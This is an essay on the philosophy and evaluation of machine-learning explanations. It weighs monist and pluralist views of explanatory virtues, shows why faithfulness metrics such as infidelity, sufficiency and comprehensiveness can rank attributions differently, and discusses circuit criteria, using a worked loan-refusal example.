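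A better monist answer is that one explanation could settle every question about the model's behaviour. Räz observes that a full account of which outputs a model gives for which inputs would contain all the counterfactuals, so stating them separately would be superfluous. This is correct for a simple model, but nobody can grasp the full account of a complicated one, so people have to use approximations and particular counterfactuals. The pluralist argument from different questions therefore depends on the limits of human understanding as well as on people wanting to know different things.

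### Different users and purposes

Two people with the same question can need different explanations. This suggests another argument for pluralism: users need different balances among the virtues, and no user's needs take precedence over everyone else's, so no single balance is correct.

There is plenty of evidence that people need different things from explanations. Yao summarises a review of who wants them and why: users want systems they can use and trust, developers want to verify and improve the systems, people affected by decisions want fairness, organisations that deploy the systems want acceptance and legal compliance, and regulators want accountability. Similarly, Candiotto, Growiec and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Nurturing Knowledge*, using case studies from social science, neuroscience, medicine and the humanities, that universal approaches are inadequate because disciplines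 need fundamentally different types of explanation.

Schuster and Boge connect such needs to a trade-off between faithfulness and ease of understanding. A researcher debugging a model needs a more faithful explanation, while someone deciding whether to trust one prediction is usually better off with a more abstract one they can grasp. They quote Anders Søgaard's proposal to choose the approximation that minimises a weighted sum of its discrepancy from the model and its size. The proposal resembles monism in using one formula, but it doesn't specify the weights.

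Suppose a surrogate with 2 rules disagrees with the lender's model on 12% of applications, and a surrogate with 20 rules disagrees on 3%. (The figures are invented.) One possible score adds λ times the number of rules to the percentage of disagreements, with lower totals being better. The totals are 12 + 2λ and 3 + 20λ, so the longer surrogate scores better if λ is below 0.5 and the shorter one if it is above. A developer looking for errors might set λ at 0.1, which gives 12.2 for the short surrogate and 5 for the long one. An applicant with only five minutes to read the explanation might set it at 1, which gives 14 and 23.

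The premise that no user takes precedence is harder to defend than the premise that users' needs differ. In practice, developers may already take precedence. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) repeats a complaint that current methods reflect developers' perspective too much and other users' too little. But this is evidence of who builds the methods, not of whose needs should count most, and I know of no general reason why a developer's λ should be right for an applicant.

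A stronger objection from monists is that the best explanation may differ from the best thing to tell someone. Räz considers the idea that a layperson's explanation is a sketch of the expert's. There would then be one full explanation and many sketches, and users would disagree only about the sketches. But he argues that if the lender doesn't say how the sketch departs from the full explanation, the applicant may be misled, and if it does, the applicant faces the overload that the sketch was meant to prevent. Experts need sketches too, because the complete history of one output includes the whole model, its training process and its training data, which is more than anyone could grasp. Someone still has to decide what to leave out for an expert, so the weights matter there too.

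Knowing the purpose helps with this decision but seldom determines an exact weight, and an exact weight may not be necessary. The applicant can choose between the two surrogates knowing only that λ should be above 0.5.

*Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for medical AI, gives a reason to consider an explanation's purpose when evaluating it. An explanation that highlights a peripheral area of a scan can seem plausible without helping with the clinical task, so the framework assesses usefulness separately from plausibility and faithfulness.

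### Explanation without a single theory

Räz defends pluralism about both machine learning interpretability and scientific explanation. Interpretability is heterogeneous because explanations differ in what they explain, what they contrast it with, whom they are for and how general they are. Scientific explanation is presumably heterogeneous too, since philosophers have proposed theories of it for decades without agreeing on one.

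Räz argues that variety among scientific explanations doesn't imply variety among explanations of models, because machine learning is not the same thing as science. The disagreement among philosophers still matters, because it means that showing an explanation fits some philosophical theory doesn't show that it is good.

One example is the deductive-nomological theory, on which an explanation deduces the phenomenon from general laws and particular conditions. Some philosophers have argued that neural networks are easy to explain on this theory, because one can deduce the output from the network's configuration and the input. Schuster and Boge doubt that a network counts as a law. They also recall a standard objection, that one can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, although the shadow doesn't explain the height. Deducing the refusal from millions of parameters would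 satisfy the theory, but the applicant still wouldn't understand why they were refused.

Philosophers' failure to agree on a single theory is some evidence against monism, but they may not have found the right theory yet. Still, anyone who carries a virtue over from the philosophy of science has the burden of justifying it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this burden in part, saying that their properties are virtues *if* the four accounts they draw on are right about what to value.

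### Truth as the only aim

On the simplest monist proposal, an explanation of a model is a set of claims about it, and claims are supposed to be true, so the more accurate explanation is always the better one.

Ranking explanations by truth alone would make a complete description of a network the best explanation of it. As Schuster and Boge say, such a description is too complex for anyone to understand. Truth also doesn't separate a precise explanation from a vague one if both are accurate. A monist could answer that the precise one contains more truth, but the complete description contains the most, so the best explanation would again be one that no one can understand.

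Räz discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that avoids the conflict between truth and simplicity. She rejects approximate explanations of opaque models because they are bound to be wrong somewhere, and recommends models simple enough to understand as they are, such as short lists of rules. The model is then its own explanation, which makes the explanation both faithful and easy to grasp. Räz worries that simple models might predict less well, which would be a loss of truth about the world instead of truth about the model. But he cites results suggesting that the loss is small for tabular data, and thinks people should prefer interpretable models if those results hold. Loan applications are tabular data, so the lender may have no good reason to use an opaque model. However, Rudin's proposal works by changing the model, so it doesn't rank explanations of a model that is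 already opaque.

Someone could give faithfulness priority over the other virtues and still use them to break ties, so whether it should at least come first is a separate question.

### Usefulness as the only aim

Another kind of monist treats explanations as tools and judges them by how well they do their job. On this view, researchers should give people or programs a task and measure how much each explanation helps.

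Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe a proposal of this sort by Nanda and colleagues. It is to choose proxy tasks on which success would mean progress towards an ultimate goal, and to judge interpretability research by results on those tasks. One attraction is that measures such as a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error say little about whether its features correspond to anything in the model. (This is a proposal about measuring progress, and one can accept it without believing that usefulness is all that matters.)

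Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task is informative only if the explanation captures structure that matters outside that task. They cite classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features that failed when the data changed, and model edits that stopped working on rephrased prompts. To know whether an explanation will stay useful, one has to know something about why it works.

A monist about usefulness can accept all of this. Truth would then be valuable as a sign of future usefulness, and the objection would apply to badly chosen proxies for usefulness, not to usefulness as the aim. One problem this answer doesn't solve is that a false explanation can be useful to the person who gives it. If the lender's only task were to reduce complaints, a soothing but inaccurate paragraph might score higher than a true one.

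The other problem is that usefulness is not one quantity. Joshi and colleagues propose that different tasks require researchers to identify a model's internal variables to different degrees. Sorting inputs into two classes may require only a mixture of the variables. Steering a model may require finding the group of dimensions that carries a concept, and editing a piece of knowledge may require each variable individually. This partly supports the monist, because an explanation that identifies each variable will work for all three tasks. But such an explanation will also tend to be harder to obtain, and it doesn't help the applicant who wants to know how much to borrow. When tasks favor different explanations, the monist has to weight the tasks, and those weights are as unsettled as the weights on virtues were.

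### Probability as the only measure

The most developed case for a single measure comes from Bayesian reasoning. It can be set out as follows:

1. The best explanation is the one that is most probable given the evidence.
2. Every genuine virtue affects that probability, through either the fit or the prior.
3. Probabilities are single numbers, so any two explanations can be compared.
4. Therefore, explanations have a complete ranking, and the rules of probability fix the weights.

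Wojtowicz and DeDeo supply most of the second premise. People judge explanations by many values, whereas Bayesian reasoning has room for only one quantity, the explanation's posterior probability (its probability given the data). Wojtowicz and DeDeo resolve this apparent conflict by treating the values as parts of that quantity. The logarithm of the posterior is the sum of descriptiveness, co-explanation, a set of theoretical values such as simplicity, a term for background knowledge, and a constant that is the same for every explanation.

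With one assumption about simplicity, this sum becomes *hv*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's log fit minus complexity, plus a constant. For an explanation *E* and observations *x*, Bayes's theorem is

P(*E* | *x*) = P(*x* | *E*) P(*E*) / P(*x*).

Let *k*(*E*) be the length in bits of the shortest description of *E* in some fixed language, and let each extra bit halve the prior probability:

P(*E*) = 2⁻ᵏ⁽ᴱ⁾ / *Z*.

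The constant *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Such a constant exists as long as no complete description is also the beginning of a longer one. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

log P(*E* | *x*) = log P(*x* | *E*) − *k*(*E*) − log *Z* − log P(*x*).

The last two terms don't depend on *E*. Ranking explanations by log fit minus complexity is therefore the same as ranking them by posterior probability, and one bit of length cancels one bit of log fit.

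The debt-ratio example offers two explanations of a loan model. Either its refusals have a shared cause, or it handles loan amount and income separately. Suppose the shared cause takes 12 bits to describe and the separate causes take 10. The investigator first tests one approved application and finds that raising the loan and lowering the income both lead to refusal. She then tests ten applications instead, and finds that both changes lead to refusal in five and neither does in the other five.

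| | Log fit | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One application: shared cause | −1.00 | 12 | −13.00 |
| One application: separate causes | −1.03 | 10 | −11.03 |
| Ten applications: shared cause | −10.00 | 12 | −22.00 |
| Ten applications: separate causes | −22.52 | 10 | −32.52 |

After one application, the separate causes are about four times as probable as the shared cause, because their description is shorter. After ten, the shared cause is more than 1,400 times as probable as the separate causes. Neither result requires anyone to decide how much simplicity should count against fit.

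Pluralists can reply that somebody did decide, by choosing the language and the prior. In a language with a single word for the ratio of debt to income, the shared cause might take 9 bits instead of 12. It would then score higher after one application, at −10.00 against −11.03. Wojtowicz and DeDeo themselves say that the right measure of simplicity generally depends on context, and that people evaluate explanations relative to a background set of concepts.

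Monists reply that this matters less as evidence accumulates. With ten applications, the shared-cause explanation ranks higher in both languages. For Kolmogorov complexity, switching between general-purpose programming languages provably changes the length of every explanation's shortest program by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the languages. Enough data will outweigh that difference. But the translator could be thousands of bits long, and rival explanations may differ by only a few bits.

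The rules of probability fix the weight of descriptiveness relative to co-explanation, but they don't fix the weight of simplicity relative to either. Someone who wants length to count double can subtract 2*k*(*E*) instead of *k*(*E*). This corresponds to a prior in which each extra bit divides the probability by four, which is just as consistent with Bayes's theorem as a prior that divides it by two. Wojtowicz and DeDeo recommend equal weights, but they also say the appropriate amount of simplicity depends on the domain.

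A monist can defend the original weight by treating the score as the length of a message that first describes the explanation and then uses it to encode the observations. The first part takes *k*(*E*) bits and the second takes about −log P(*x* | *E*) bits, so the best explanation gives the shortest message, and bits in both parts count equally. This is a good reason for the weight if the aim is compression. But if the aim is to inform an applicant, who reads the explanation and never sees the encoded observations, it is not obvious why bits in the two parts should count equally.

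Another reply is that many explanations don't assign probabilities to anything. Wojtowicz and DeDeo's framework requires an explanation to supply a probability distribution over events, and neither a heat map of an image nor a list of SHAP scores does this. The score of 2.5% for the refused applicant's loan amount is an average over many orders of switching features, so it doesn't predict the result of any one switch. Monists could add a rule for deriving predictions from the scores, but different rules would give different fits, and the formula would then rank the combination of method and rule. They could also say that something which predicts nothing is not an explanation. This would be consistent, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi's demand for falsifiability suggests the same conclusion, but the formula would no longer rank some of the most widely used methods.

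The most serious reply is that probability doesn't measure understanding. Suppose an explanation consists of a surrogate and the fact that it matches 95% of the lender's decisions, so that each of its predictions has a probability of 0.95. It loses an average of about 0.29 bits of log fit per decision, while a complete copy of the network loses nothing. If the network has a million parameters of 16 bits each, the copy is 16 million bits long, and it scores higher than the surrogate after about 56 million decisions. No lender has that many applicants, but an investigator can run the model on invented ones. The abundance of data that helped the monist with the choice of language therefore also leads the formula to give a higher score to an explanation that nobody can understand.

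Wojtowicz and DeDeo say that the contents of a highly predictive black box might scarcely count as an explanation, and that an explanation must be intelligible before anyone can ask about its value. A monist could accept this by considering only explanations that people can read, and ranking those by probability. This is sensible, but it gives up the claim that only probability matters. Intelligibility now counts in its own right, and somebody has to decide how much of it is enough, and for whom.

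### Several signs of one aim

Someone can be a pluralist about the signs of a good explanation and a monist about what they are signs of. A doctor may use temperature, a blood test and a scan to decide whether a patient has a particular infection. None of the tests is privileged, but they all test for the same infection.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take this position, at least officially. They call their framework pluralist, but they define virtues as reliable indicators of truth and say that scientific explanation aims at truth. If this is right, the virtues have correct weights, whether or not anyone knows them, because each should count for as much as it adds to the probability that the explanation is true. Researchers could try to estimate the weights by building networks with known mechanisms and checking which virtues the correct explanations tend to have. Pluralism about indicators would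 therefore still allow explanations to be ranked on one scale, by how likely they are to be true.

Estimating the weights would be difficult. Schuster and Boge stress that real models usually have no known correct explanation to compare with, and weights that work for small artificial networks might not carry over to large ones. But a monist can admit that the right weights are hard to find without conceding that they don't exist.

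However, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own arguments don't quite fit their definition. Their trace of every calculation in a network is true, but it is a bad explanation because nobody learns much from it. This suggests that understanding is an aim in addition to truth. They also say that testing for practical usefulness ensures that methods help researchers with tasks they care about, which is a reason to want usefulness even where it is not a sign of truth.

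The disagreement between pluralists and monists therefore comes down to how many aims explanations have. The arguments from different questions and different users are most convincing as arguments about aims, since a regulator, a developer and an applicant need explanations for different purposes. Each single aim also gives the wrong answer somewhere: ranking by truth alone puts the trace first, ranking by usefulness alone can put the soothing paragraph first, and ranking by probability alone eventually puts the copy of the network first. Some weighted combination of aims might still be correct, but none of the monist proposals supplies the weights.

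### Whether pluralism licenses any preference

One objection to pluralism is that it leads to relativism, because if no weighting is privileged, anyone can defend any explanation by choosing suitable weights.

Taken literally, the charge that "anything goes" is false, because no choice of positive weights can rank an explanation above one that dominates it. But dominance rules out few explanations when there are many virtues, so pluralists need a further reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a common distinction between pluralists, who offer standards for each context, and relativists, who hold that all views are equally valid. It adds that the boundary is contested, since many relativists also accept standards that vary with context, and that critics of "anything goes" tend to attack a straw man.

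Räz describes two threats to the objectivity of explanations. One is that they may depend on the person receiving them. An explanation succeeds only if people can grasp it, and if this varied from person to person, so would whether the explanation was good. Räz answers that some dependence on context is harmless, because context can determine what a person is asking without determining which facts answer the question. If a rejected applicant asks which nearby inputs would have reversed the decision, a correct answer has to draw on where the model's decisions actually change, regardless of the applicant's state of mind. In science, the community also judges whether people can grasp an explanation, rather than leaving this to each individual, and its judgment can be wrong.

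The other threat is a lack of truth. To make an explanation easy to grasp, people usually have to idealise, that is, deliberately distort some facts. Räz thinks idealisation is normal in science, but that people should at least label it. The labels often disappear in later work, and readers then mistake an idealised account for a description of what really happens. He doesn't think either threat can be removed completely, because an explanation has to be both graspable and grounded in facts, and meeting one requirement makes it harder to meet the other.

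He also hopes that researchers could draw up a limited set of reasonable requests for explanation, each with a limited set of acceptable answers. There would then be several kinds of good explanation, but not an unlimited number. He says nobody has identified these sets yet, so the proposal is still a plan for future work and does not fully answer the charge.

Schuster and Boge come closer to a working test. They call their position strongly pluralist, but they require every trustworthy explanation to meet two conditions. Each method has to give similar explanations for similar cases and different ones for different cases, and different methods with the same goal have to agree. They judge similarity by input and output together, so two nearly identical applications with opposite outcomes need not count as similar. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since several methods could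 agree and all be wrong.

These requirements limit what a pluralist can defend, because a method that fails them is ruled out no matter how much weight someone gives its other virtues. But they leave some discretion. In Schuster and Boge's definitions, the required degree of similarity depends on context, and so does the way to compare a heat map with a list of scores. A lender that made these choices after seeing the results could still let its favourite method pass.

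## Why tests of faithfulness rank the same explanations differently

Even a monist who ranks explanations by faithfulness alone has to choose a test of faithfulness, and the published tests can rank the same explanations differently. Whether this is a problem for monism depends on why the rankings differ.

### Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Most tests of faithfulness change the input and record how the model's output changes. Let *x* be the applicant's data and *s*(*x*) the model's score for the decision it made. The lender's model refused the loan, so a higher score means stronger support for refusal. Shanklin and colleagues compare three published tests.

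Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, applies to attributions. If φ is the list of attribution scores and *I* is a random change that the tester subtracts from the input, then

INFD(φ) = 𝔼[(φ·*I* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)])²].

The product φ·*I* multiplies the change in each feature by that feature's attribution and adds up the results, which gives the drop in score that the attribution predicts. The square brackets contain the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better.

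The other two tests come from DeYoung and colleagues (2020). They apply to a rationale, a set *R* of features that an explanation singles out as important:

SUFF(*R*) = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with only *R*)

COMP(*R*) = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)

Sufficiency is how far the score drops when the model sees only the rationale. A smaller drop is better, since a good rationale should be enough to support the decision. Comprehensiveness is how far the score drops when the model sees everything except the rationale, and a larger drop is better. To apply these tests to an attribution, researchers usually take its highest-scoring features as the rationale. Removing a feature from a text can mean deleting a word, while removing one from a loan application usually means replacing the applicant's value with a baseline such as the average.

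### A reversal with four features

Shanklin and colleagues call two tests rank-non-equivalent if there is some model, some input and some pair of explanations of the same output that the tests put in opposite orders. They prove this for every pair of the three tests with one small example. Their features have no names, but suppose they are the applicant's loan amount, income, existing debt and credit history. The model's score for refusal depends on which features keep the applicant's values and which the tester replaces with the baseline:

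| Features that keep the applicant's values | Score for refusal |
|---|---|
| All four | 20 |
| All but loan amount | 8 |
| All but income | 17 |
| All but debt | 18 |
| All but history | 19 |
| Loan amount and income | 1 |
| Income and debt | 7 |
| Debt and history | 6 |
| Loan amount and history | 5 |

Replacing the features one at a time therefore lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three rival attributions, with scores for the features in the same order, get these results:

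| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12, 3, 2, 1 | Loan amount, income | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B: 2, 4, 3, 1 | Income, debt | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C: 2, 1, 4, 3 | Debt, history | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Infidelity here is the average squared error over changes to one feature at a time, all equally likely. A matches the four drops exactly, so its infidelity is 0. B is wrong by 10, 1, 1 and 0, so its infidelity is (100 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 25.5. With only B's top two features, the score is 7, so B's sufficiency is 20 − 7 = 13. Without them, the score is 5, so its comprehensiveness is 20 − 5 = 15.

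Each attribution comes first on one test. A is best on infidelity, B on sufficiency and C on comprehensiveness.

The model in the example is an ordinary one. Replacing a feature with its baseline never raises the score for refusal, and dividing every score by 20 turns it into a probability without changing any rankings. The two tests rank the rationales differently because the features interact. The loan amount has a large effect when the other three features keep the applicant's values, but the loan amount and income alone barely support refusal, with a score of 1. That score gives A the worst sufficiency. It also gives C the best comprehensiveness, because removing debt and history leaves only the loan amount and income. If each feature's effect were independent of the others, sufficiency and comprehensiveness would add up to the same total for every rationale, so the two tests would rank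 rationales the same way.

### Three choices behind every test

Shanklin and colleagues break tests of this kind down into three design choices: which changed inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number. They rewrite eight published tests in this form and show that each still ranks every pair of explanations the same way.

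| Test | Inputs compared with the original | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes | The actual drop is close to the predicted drop | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features at baseline | Sets with more attribution cause larger drops | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | Large drop | One comparison |
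| Area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) | The top region of an image randomised, then the top two, and so on | Large drop | Mean |
| Prediction gap, important features | Random changes to the top features | Large change in either direction | Mean |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | Small drop | One comparison |
| Insertion | The top features restored step by step to a blurred image | High score | Mean |
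| Prediction gap, unimportant features | Random changes to the other features | Small change in either direction | Mean |

Some pairs of tests differ in only one respect. Comprehensiveness and AOPC both give an explanation a better score when removing the features it ranks highest causes a large drop in the model's output, but comprehensiveness removes one set of features and AOPC removes a series of growing sets. AOPC differs from the prediction gap on important features in that it depends on the direction of the change. If an attribution ranks the applicant's long employment as the most important feature, and replacing it with the average raises the model's output for refusal, the attribution's prediction gap score improves because the output changed, while its AOPC score worsens because the feature was not supporting the refusal.

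How a test combines its results can matter just as much. Doubling every score in attribution A from the four-feature example, to 24, 6, 4 and 2, raises its infidelity from 0 to 39.5, which is worse than C's 28. But faithfulness correlation, computed by replacing one feature at a time, gives the doubled attribution a perfect 1, because its scores are exactly proportional to the drops, and gives C about −0.36. Both tests use the same four changed inputs and drops, but only infidelity penalises an attribution for having the wrong scale.

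The analysis covers only tests that change the model's inputs and leave the model alone, which excludes, for example, tests that retrain the model without certain features. Shanklin and colleagues also accept that the boundary between judging a response and combining the responses is partly a matter of convention, since a step of the calculation can sometimes move from one to the other.

### How much the tests disagree in practice

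Rank non-equivalence requires only one example, so it doesn't tell us how often tests disagree about real explanations. In an early study, Tomsett and colleagues (2020) applied reliability checks from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, to tests of saliency maps. Shanklin and colleagues report that the study found the tests did not measure the same notion of fidelity. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia, 2026) cites LATEC, a large-scale benchmark by Klein and colleagues (2024), for the point that the choice of metric can lead to conflicting rankings.

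Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) found more agreement in *DocXEval*. They applied 13 explanation methods to four models that classify documents, label the words in forms and receipts, and answer questions about a page. They scored the methods on eight datasets with 17 metrics, nine of them for faithfulness, and calculated the rank correlations between the faithfulness metrics. (A rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.) Five of the nine, including AOPC, sufficiency and faithfulness correlation, agreed strongly. A sixth, sensitivity-n, correlated with other faithfulness metrics at around 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity and monotonicity did not correlate with the rest.

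Sufficiency and AOPC agreed even though they measure different things, and a similar difference reversed the order of B and C in the four-feature example. But Saifullah and colleagues used the same groups of features (whole words and patches of the image) and the same baselines for nearly all the faithfulness metrics, which removed some of the ways tests can differ. They also averaged each score over a dataset, using up to 1,000 documents, before ranking the methods. Two tests can agree about which method does better on average and still disagree about the explanations of one document. Faithfulness correlation ranked the methods very similarly whether they replaced 20%, 40% or 60% of the features, so that choice made little difference in their experiments.

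Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, looked at agreement within individual cases, where a case is one model trained on one random split of one dataset. They proposed a test that turns an explanation into a predictor by adding up the effects it gives for each feature at its current value. The explanation's score is the predictor's *R*² on new data, which is 1 if the predictor reproduces the model's outputs perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing their average.

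Selbæk and Hammer ranked four methods in 1,040 cases from 13 real datasets: SHAP, LIME, and two methods that plot how the model's output varies with each feature. Within a case, their test had an average rank correlation of 0.43 with infidelity and 0.45 with faithfulness correlation. Two rankings of four methods have a correlation of 0.4 if the best method in one is third in the other and the other three keep their order. When Selbæk and Hammer pooled all the cases before ranking, the correlations were 0.12 and 0.63. The pooled figures mix differences between explanation methods with differences between models and datasets, so the within-case figures are more relevant to someone choosing a method for one model.

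Even a single test can rank explanations differently when its settings change. Karagoz and colleagues studied tests that compare a heat map with the part of an image it should highlight, though they note that a good match doesn't establish faithfulness. The "soft" form of these tests uses the heat map's strength at every location, while the "hard" form, in their main comparison, keeps only the top 10% of locations and treats them all alike. Someone testing faithfulness faces the same choice between using a whole attribution and using only its top features.

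They marked each target in four ways, as a region, a boundary, a box and a point, and ranked the markings by how well each method's heat maps matched them. The rank correlation between soft and hard scoring was 0.67 for flat synthetic shapes, 0.42 for both brain scans and three-dimensional shapes, and −0.17 for chest scans. They repeated the analysis on 1,000 resamples and concluded that the patterns were not due to the particular sample of images.

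In their results, the ranking of explanation methods also depends on the scoring. When the target is the boundary of a three-dimensional shape, Integrated Gradients (an attribution method that adds up the model's gradients between a baseline and the input) has the best average of the four methods under soft scoring and the worst under hard scoring. The cut-off is not the only cause, because one of the four measures in the average, a measure of distance, is also defined differently in its soft form.

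### Noisy tests, rival concepts or an incomplete concept

Shanklin and colleagues give three possible reasons why the tests rank explanations differently. The tests might measure the same quantity imperfectly, they might rest on rival ideas of what faithfulness is, or the idea of faithfulness might be too incomplete to determine which test to use.

The tests may disagree because they measure the same property imperfectly, and some tests clearly are imperfect. In the document experiments, monotonicity could only be 0 or 1, and a single small irregularity made it 0, so most explanations scored 0. Infidelity gave almost all the methods nearly the same score. Saifullah and colleagues concluded that neither metric was suitable for their setting. A metric that barely distinguishes the methods will correlate poorly with other metrics, whatever it was meant to measure.

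Selbæk and Hammer checked tests of faithfulness by damaging explanations and counting how often each test ranked the intact version above the damaged one. They either added noise to the effects in the explanation or shuffled them, so that each effect had a realistic size but belonged to the wrong value of the feature. The infidelity test ranked the intact explanation above the noisy one in 76% to 96% of cases, depending on the amount of noise, but above the shuffled one in only 35%, which is worse than chance. Selbæk and Hammer think this is because infidelity mostly responds to the sizes of the effects, which shuffling preserves.

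Such failures can't explain all the disagreement, though. Faithfulness correlation and Selbæk and Hammer's own test both passed this check, ranking the intact explanation higher in 98% and 97% of comparisons on average, and yet their rank correlation on the four real methods was only 0.45. A defender of the noise explanation can point out that it is easier to recognise a damaged explanation than to order two intact ones of similar quality. The two plotting methods, for instance, differed by only 0.011 in average *R*². But if the tests had agreed about everything else and ordered that pair at random, the average correlation would have been 0.9. (The check may also flatter some of the tests, because it damages the same curves from which several of them get their attributions.)

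The four-feature example is better evidence because it contains no noise. Every score is exact and the three tests still disagree, so more data or a better approximation would not make them agree. Noise may therefore explain much of the disagreement in experiments, but not all of it.

The second possibility is that people who use different tests have different concepts of faithfulness. This does happen. Jacovi and Goldberg, for example, define faithfulness more broadly than Shanklin and colleagues do. But Shanklin and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain why the eight tests they analyse disagree. All eight judge an explanation by the model's outputs for the original input and for changed versions of it, so their users already agree about which facts matter, and the tests still give different rankings.

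This argument is weaker than it looks. Shanklin and colleagues include only tests that use nothing except those outputs, so it is no surprise that these tests share a standard. The argument does work for tests of this kind, and they limit their conclusion to them.

They favour the third possibility, and they have a separate argument for it:

1. To judge whether an explanation is accurate, we need to know what it claims.
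2. Attributions and rationales don't determine what they claim.
3. Therefore, the requirement that they be accurate doesn't determine a test.

The refusal illustrates the second premise. The explanation "debt and credit history" could mean that the refusal depends on these features, or that they would be enough for a refusal. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency tests the second. Similarly, an attribution could predict how much each feature matters, rank the features, or only pick out the top few. A, B and C are each the best answer to a different question about the same model.

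When Selbæk and Hammer added up each method's effects unchanged, the average *R*² was 0.54 for LIME and 0.80 for SHAP. When they first fitted a multiplier for each feature, LIME rose to 0.76 and SHAP only to 0.82. They argue that LIME's explanations contain the information but on the wrong scale, because the standard procedure shrinks the coefficients. Whether LIME is much less faithful than SHAP or only slightly less therefore depends on whether its explanations are meant to give the sizes of the effects or only their shapes, which more data wouldn't settle.

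A more direct experiment would change one choice at a time. If the tests disagree only because they are noisy, their rankings should converge as samples grow, even if they test different claims. If faithfulness is incomplete, rankings should converge once researchers fix the claim and the comparisons, but not from larger samples alone. The document experiments partly fit the second prediction, since the metrics shared most of their settings and many agreed. But Saifullah and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison with different settings for each metric, so it's unclear how much the shared settings contributed to the agreement.

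If noise fully explained why the tests disagree, monism would be unaffected. There would still be a correct ranking of explanations by faithfulness, but researchers wouldn't have measured it well enough yet. They could discard the tests that fail checks like Selbæk and Hammer's, improve the rest, and expect the results to converge. A monist could also respond to a dispute between rival concepts by arguing that one of them is correct.

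An incomplete concept of faithfulness is harder for monism to accommodate. The question "Which of A, B and C is the most faithful?" would then have no answer until somebody specified what the attributions were supposed to claim. Shanklin and colleagues think the setting can often determine this, and they use the legal rules for notices of credit refusals as their example. Once that is settled, judgments of faithfulness are as objective as any other measurement, and a monist can rank explanations within that setting. But many pluralists already accept a separate ranking for each setting.

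A monist could instead require every explanation to state its claim. "The refusal depends on debt and credit history" and "income and debt are enough for a refusal" would then be different explanations, each with its own appropriate test. This would help readers by making clear what they were being told, but it wouldn't produce a single ranking. The first explanation has a comprehensiveness of 19 and the second a sufficiency of 13. Ranking them would require a common scale for accuracy about different claims, which none of these tests provides.

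## Conflicts between virtues and ties that faithfulness cannot break

Even if a lender decides exactly what its explanations claim and settles on one test of faithfulness, ranking the explanations can still be difficult. The most faithful explanation may be worse than its rivals on another virtue, and several explanations that contradict each other may pass the test equally well.

### Faithfulness against simplicity and smoothness

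Subhash and colleagues say that faithfulness is often in tension with simplicity. Raising the limit on a surrogate's length from 2 rules to 20 never makes the best available surrogate less faithful, because lists of 2 rules or fewer are still allowed. If 2 rules can't reproduce the lender's model, a surrogate that short can't be perfectly faithful, but if they can, there is no conflict. How much faithfulness each extra rule adds also varies between models, so the conflict can be severe for one lender and trivial for another.

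Attributions involve a similar conflict between faithfulness and robustness, because smoothing makes them more stable but less accurate about any one point. SmoothGrad, one of the methods that Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) examine in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the model's gradient, which is its slope with respect to each feature. Suppose a model's approval score does not change with income below $40,000 and rises by one point for every $1,000 above it. The true slope is 0 at $39,000 and 1 at $41,000. If the noise has a standard deviation of $2,000, SmoothGrad gives 0.31 and 0.69. The two applicants get more similar explanations, but the applicant earning $39,000 might wrongly expect a raise of $500 to help. Any attribution that matches the true slope on both sides of $40,000 must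 change abruptly there.

### Circuits and proofs

People who look for circuits usually want them to be faithful, complete and minimal. The standard definitions come from a 2022 study of the language model GPT-2 by Wang and colleagues. Let *M* be the whole model, *C* the circuit, *F* a measure of performance on the task, and *C*∖*K* the circuit without a set of components *K*.

- Faithfulness: |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small, so the circuit does the task about as well as the model.
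- Completeness: for every set *K* of the circuit's components, |*F*(*C*∖*K*) − *F*(*M*∖*K*)| is small. Damaging the circuit and damaging the model in the same way have similar effects.
- Minimality: for every component *v* of the circuit, there is some set *K* of the circuit's other components for which |*F*(*C*∖(*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C*∖*K*)| is large. Every component makes a difference in some situation.

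*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure of faithfulness called circuit error, the proportion of inputs on which the circuit's output differs from the model's.

A small network, adapted from an example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), shows how these criteria can conflict. Two neurons, A and B, both switch on when a loan applicant's ratio of debt to income is above a limit, and the network refuses the loan if either is on. The circuit {A} is faithful because it makes the same decisions as the network. It is not complete, because if A is removed from both, the circuit never refuses anybody, while the network still refuses people through B. The circuit {A, B} is both faithful and complete.

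If "minimal" means having as few components as possible, then {A, B} is not minimal, because it would be just as faithful without B, and so completeness and minimality conflict. Under the definition above they don't, because removing B changes the decisions once A is gone, so B belongs in the circuit. Whether the two virtues conflict in this network therefore depends on how minimality is defined. Redefining minimality doesn't help when a component has a small effect that nothing else duplicates, since leaving it out makes the circuit simpler but less faithful.

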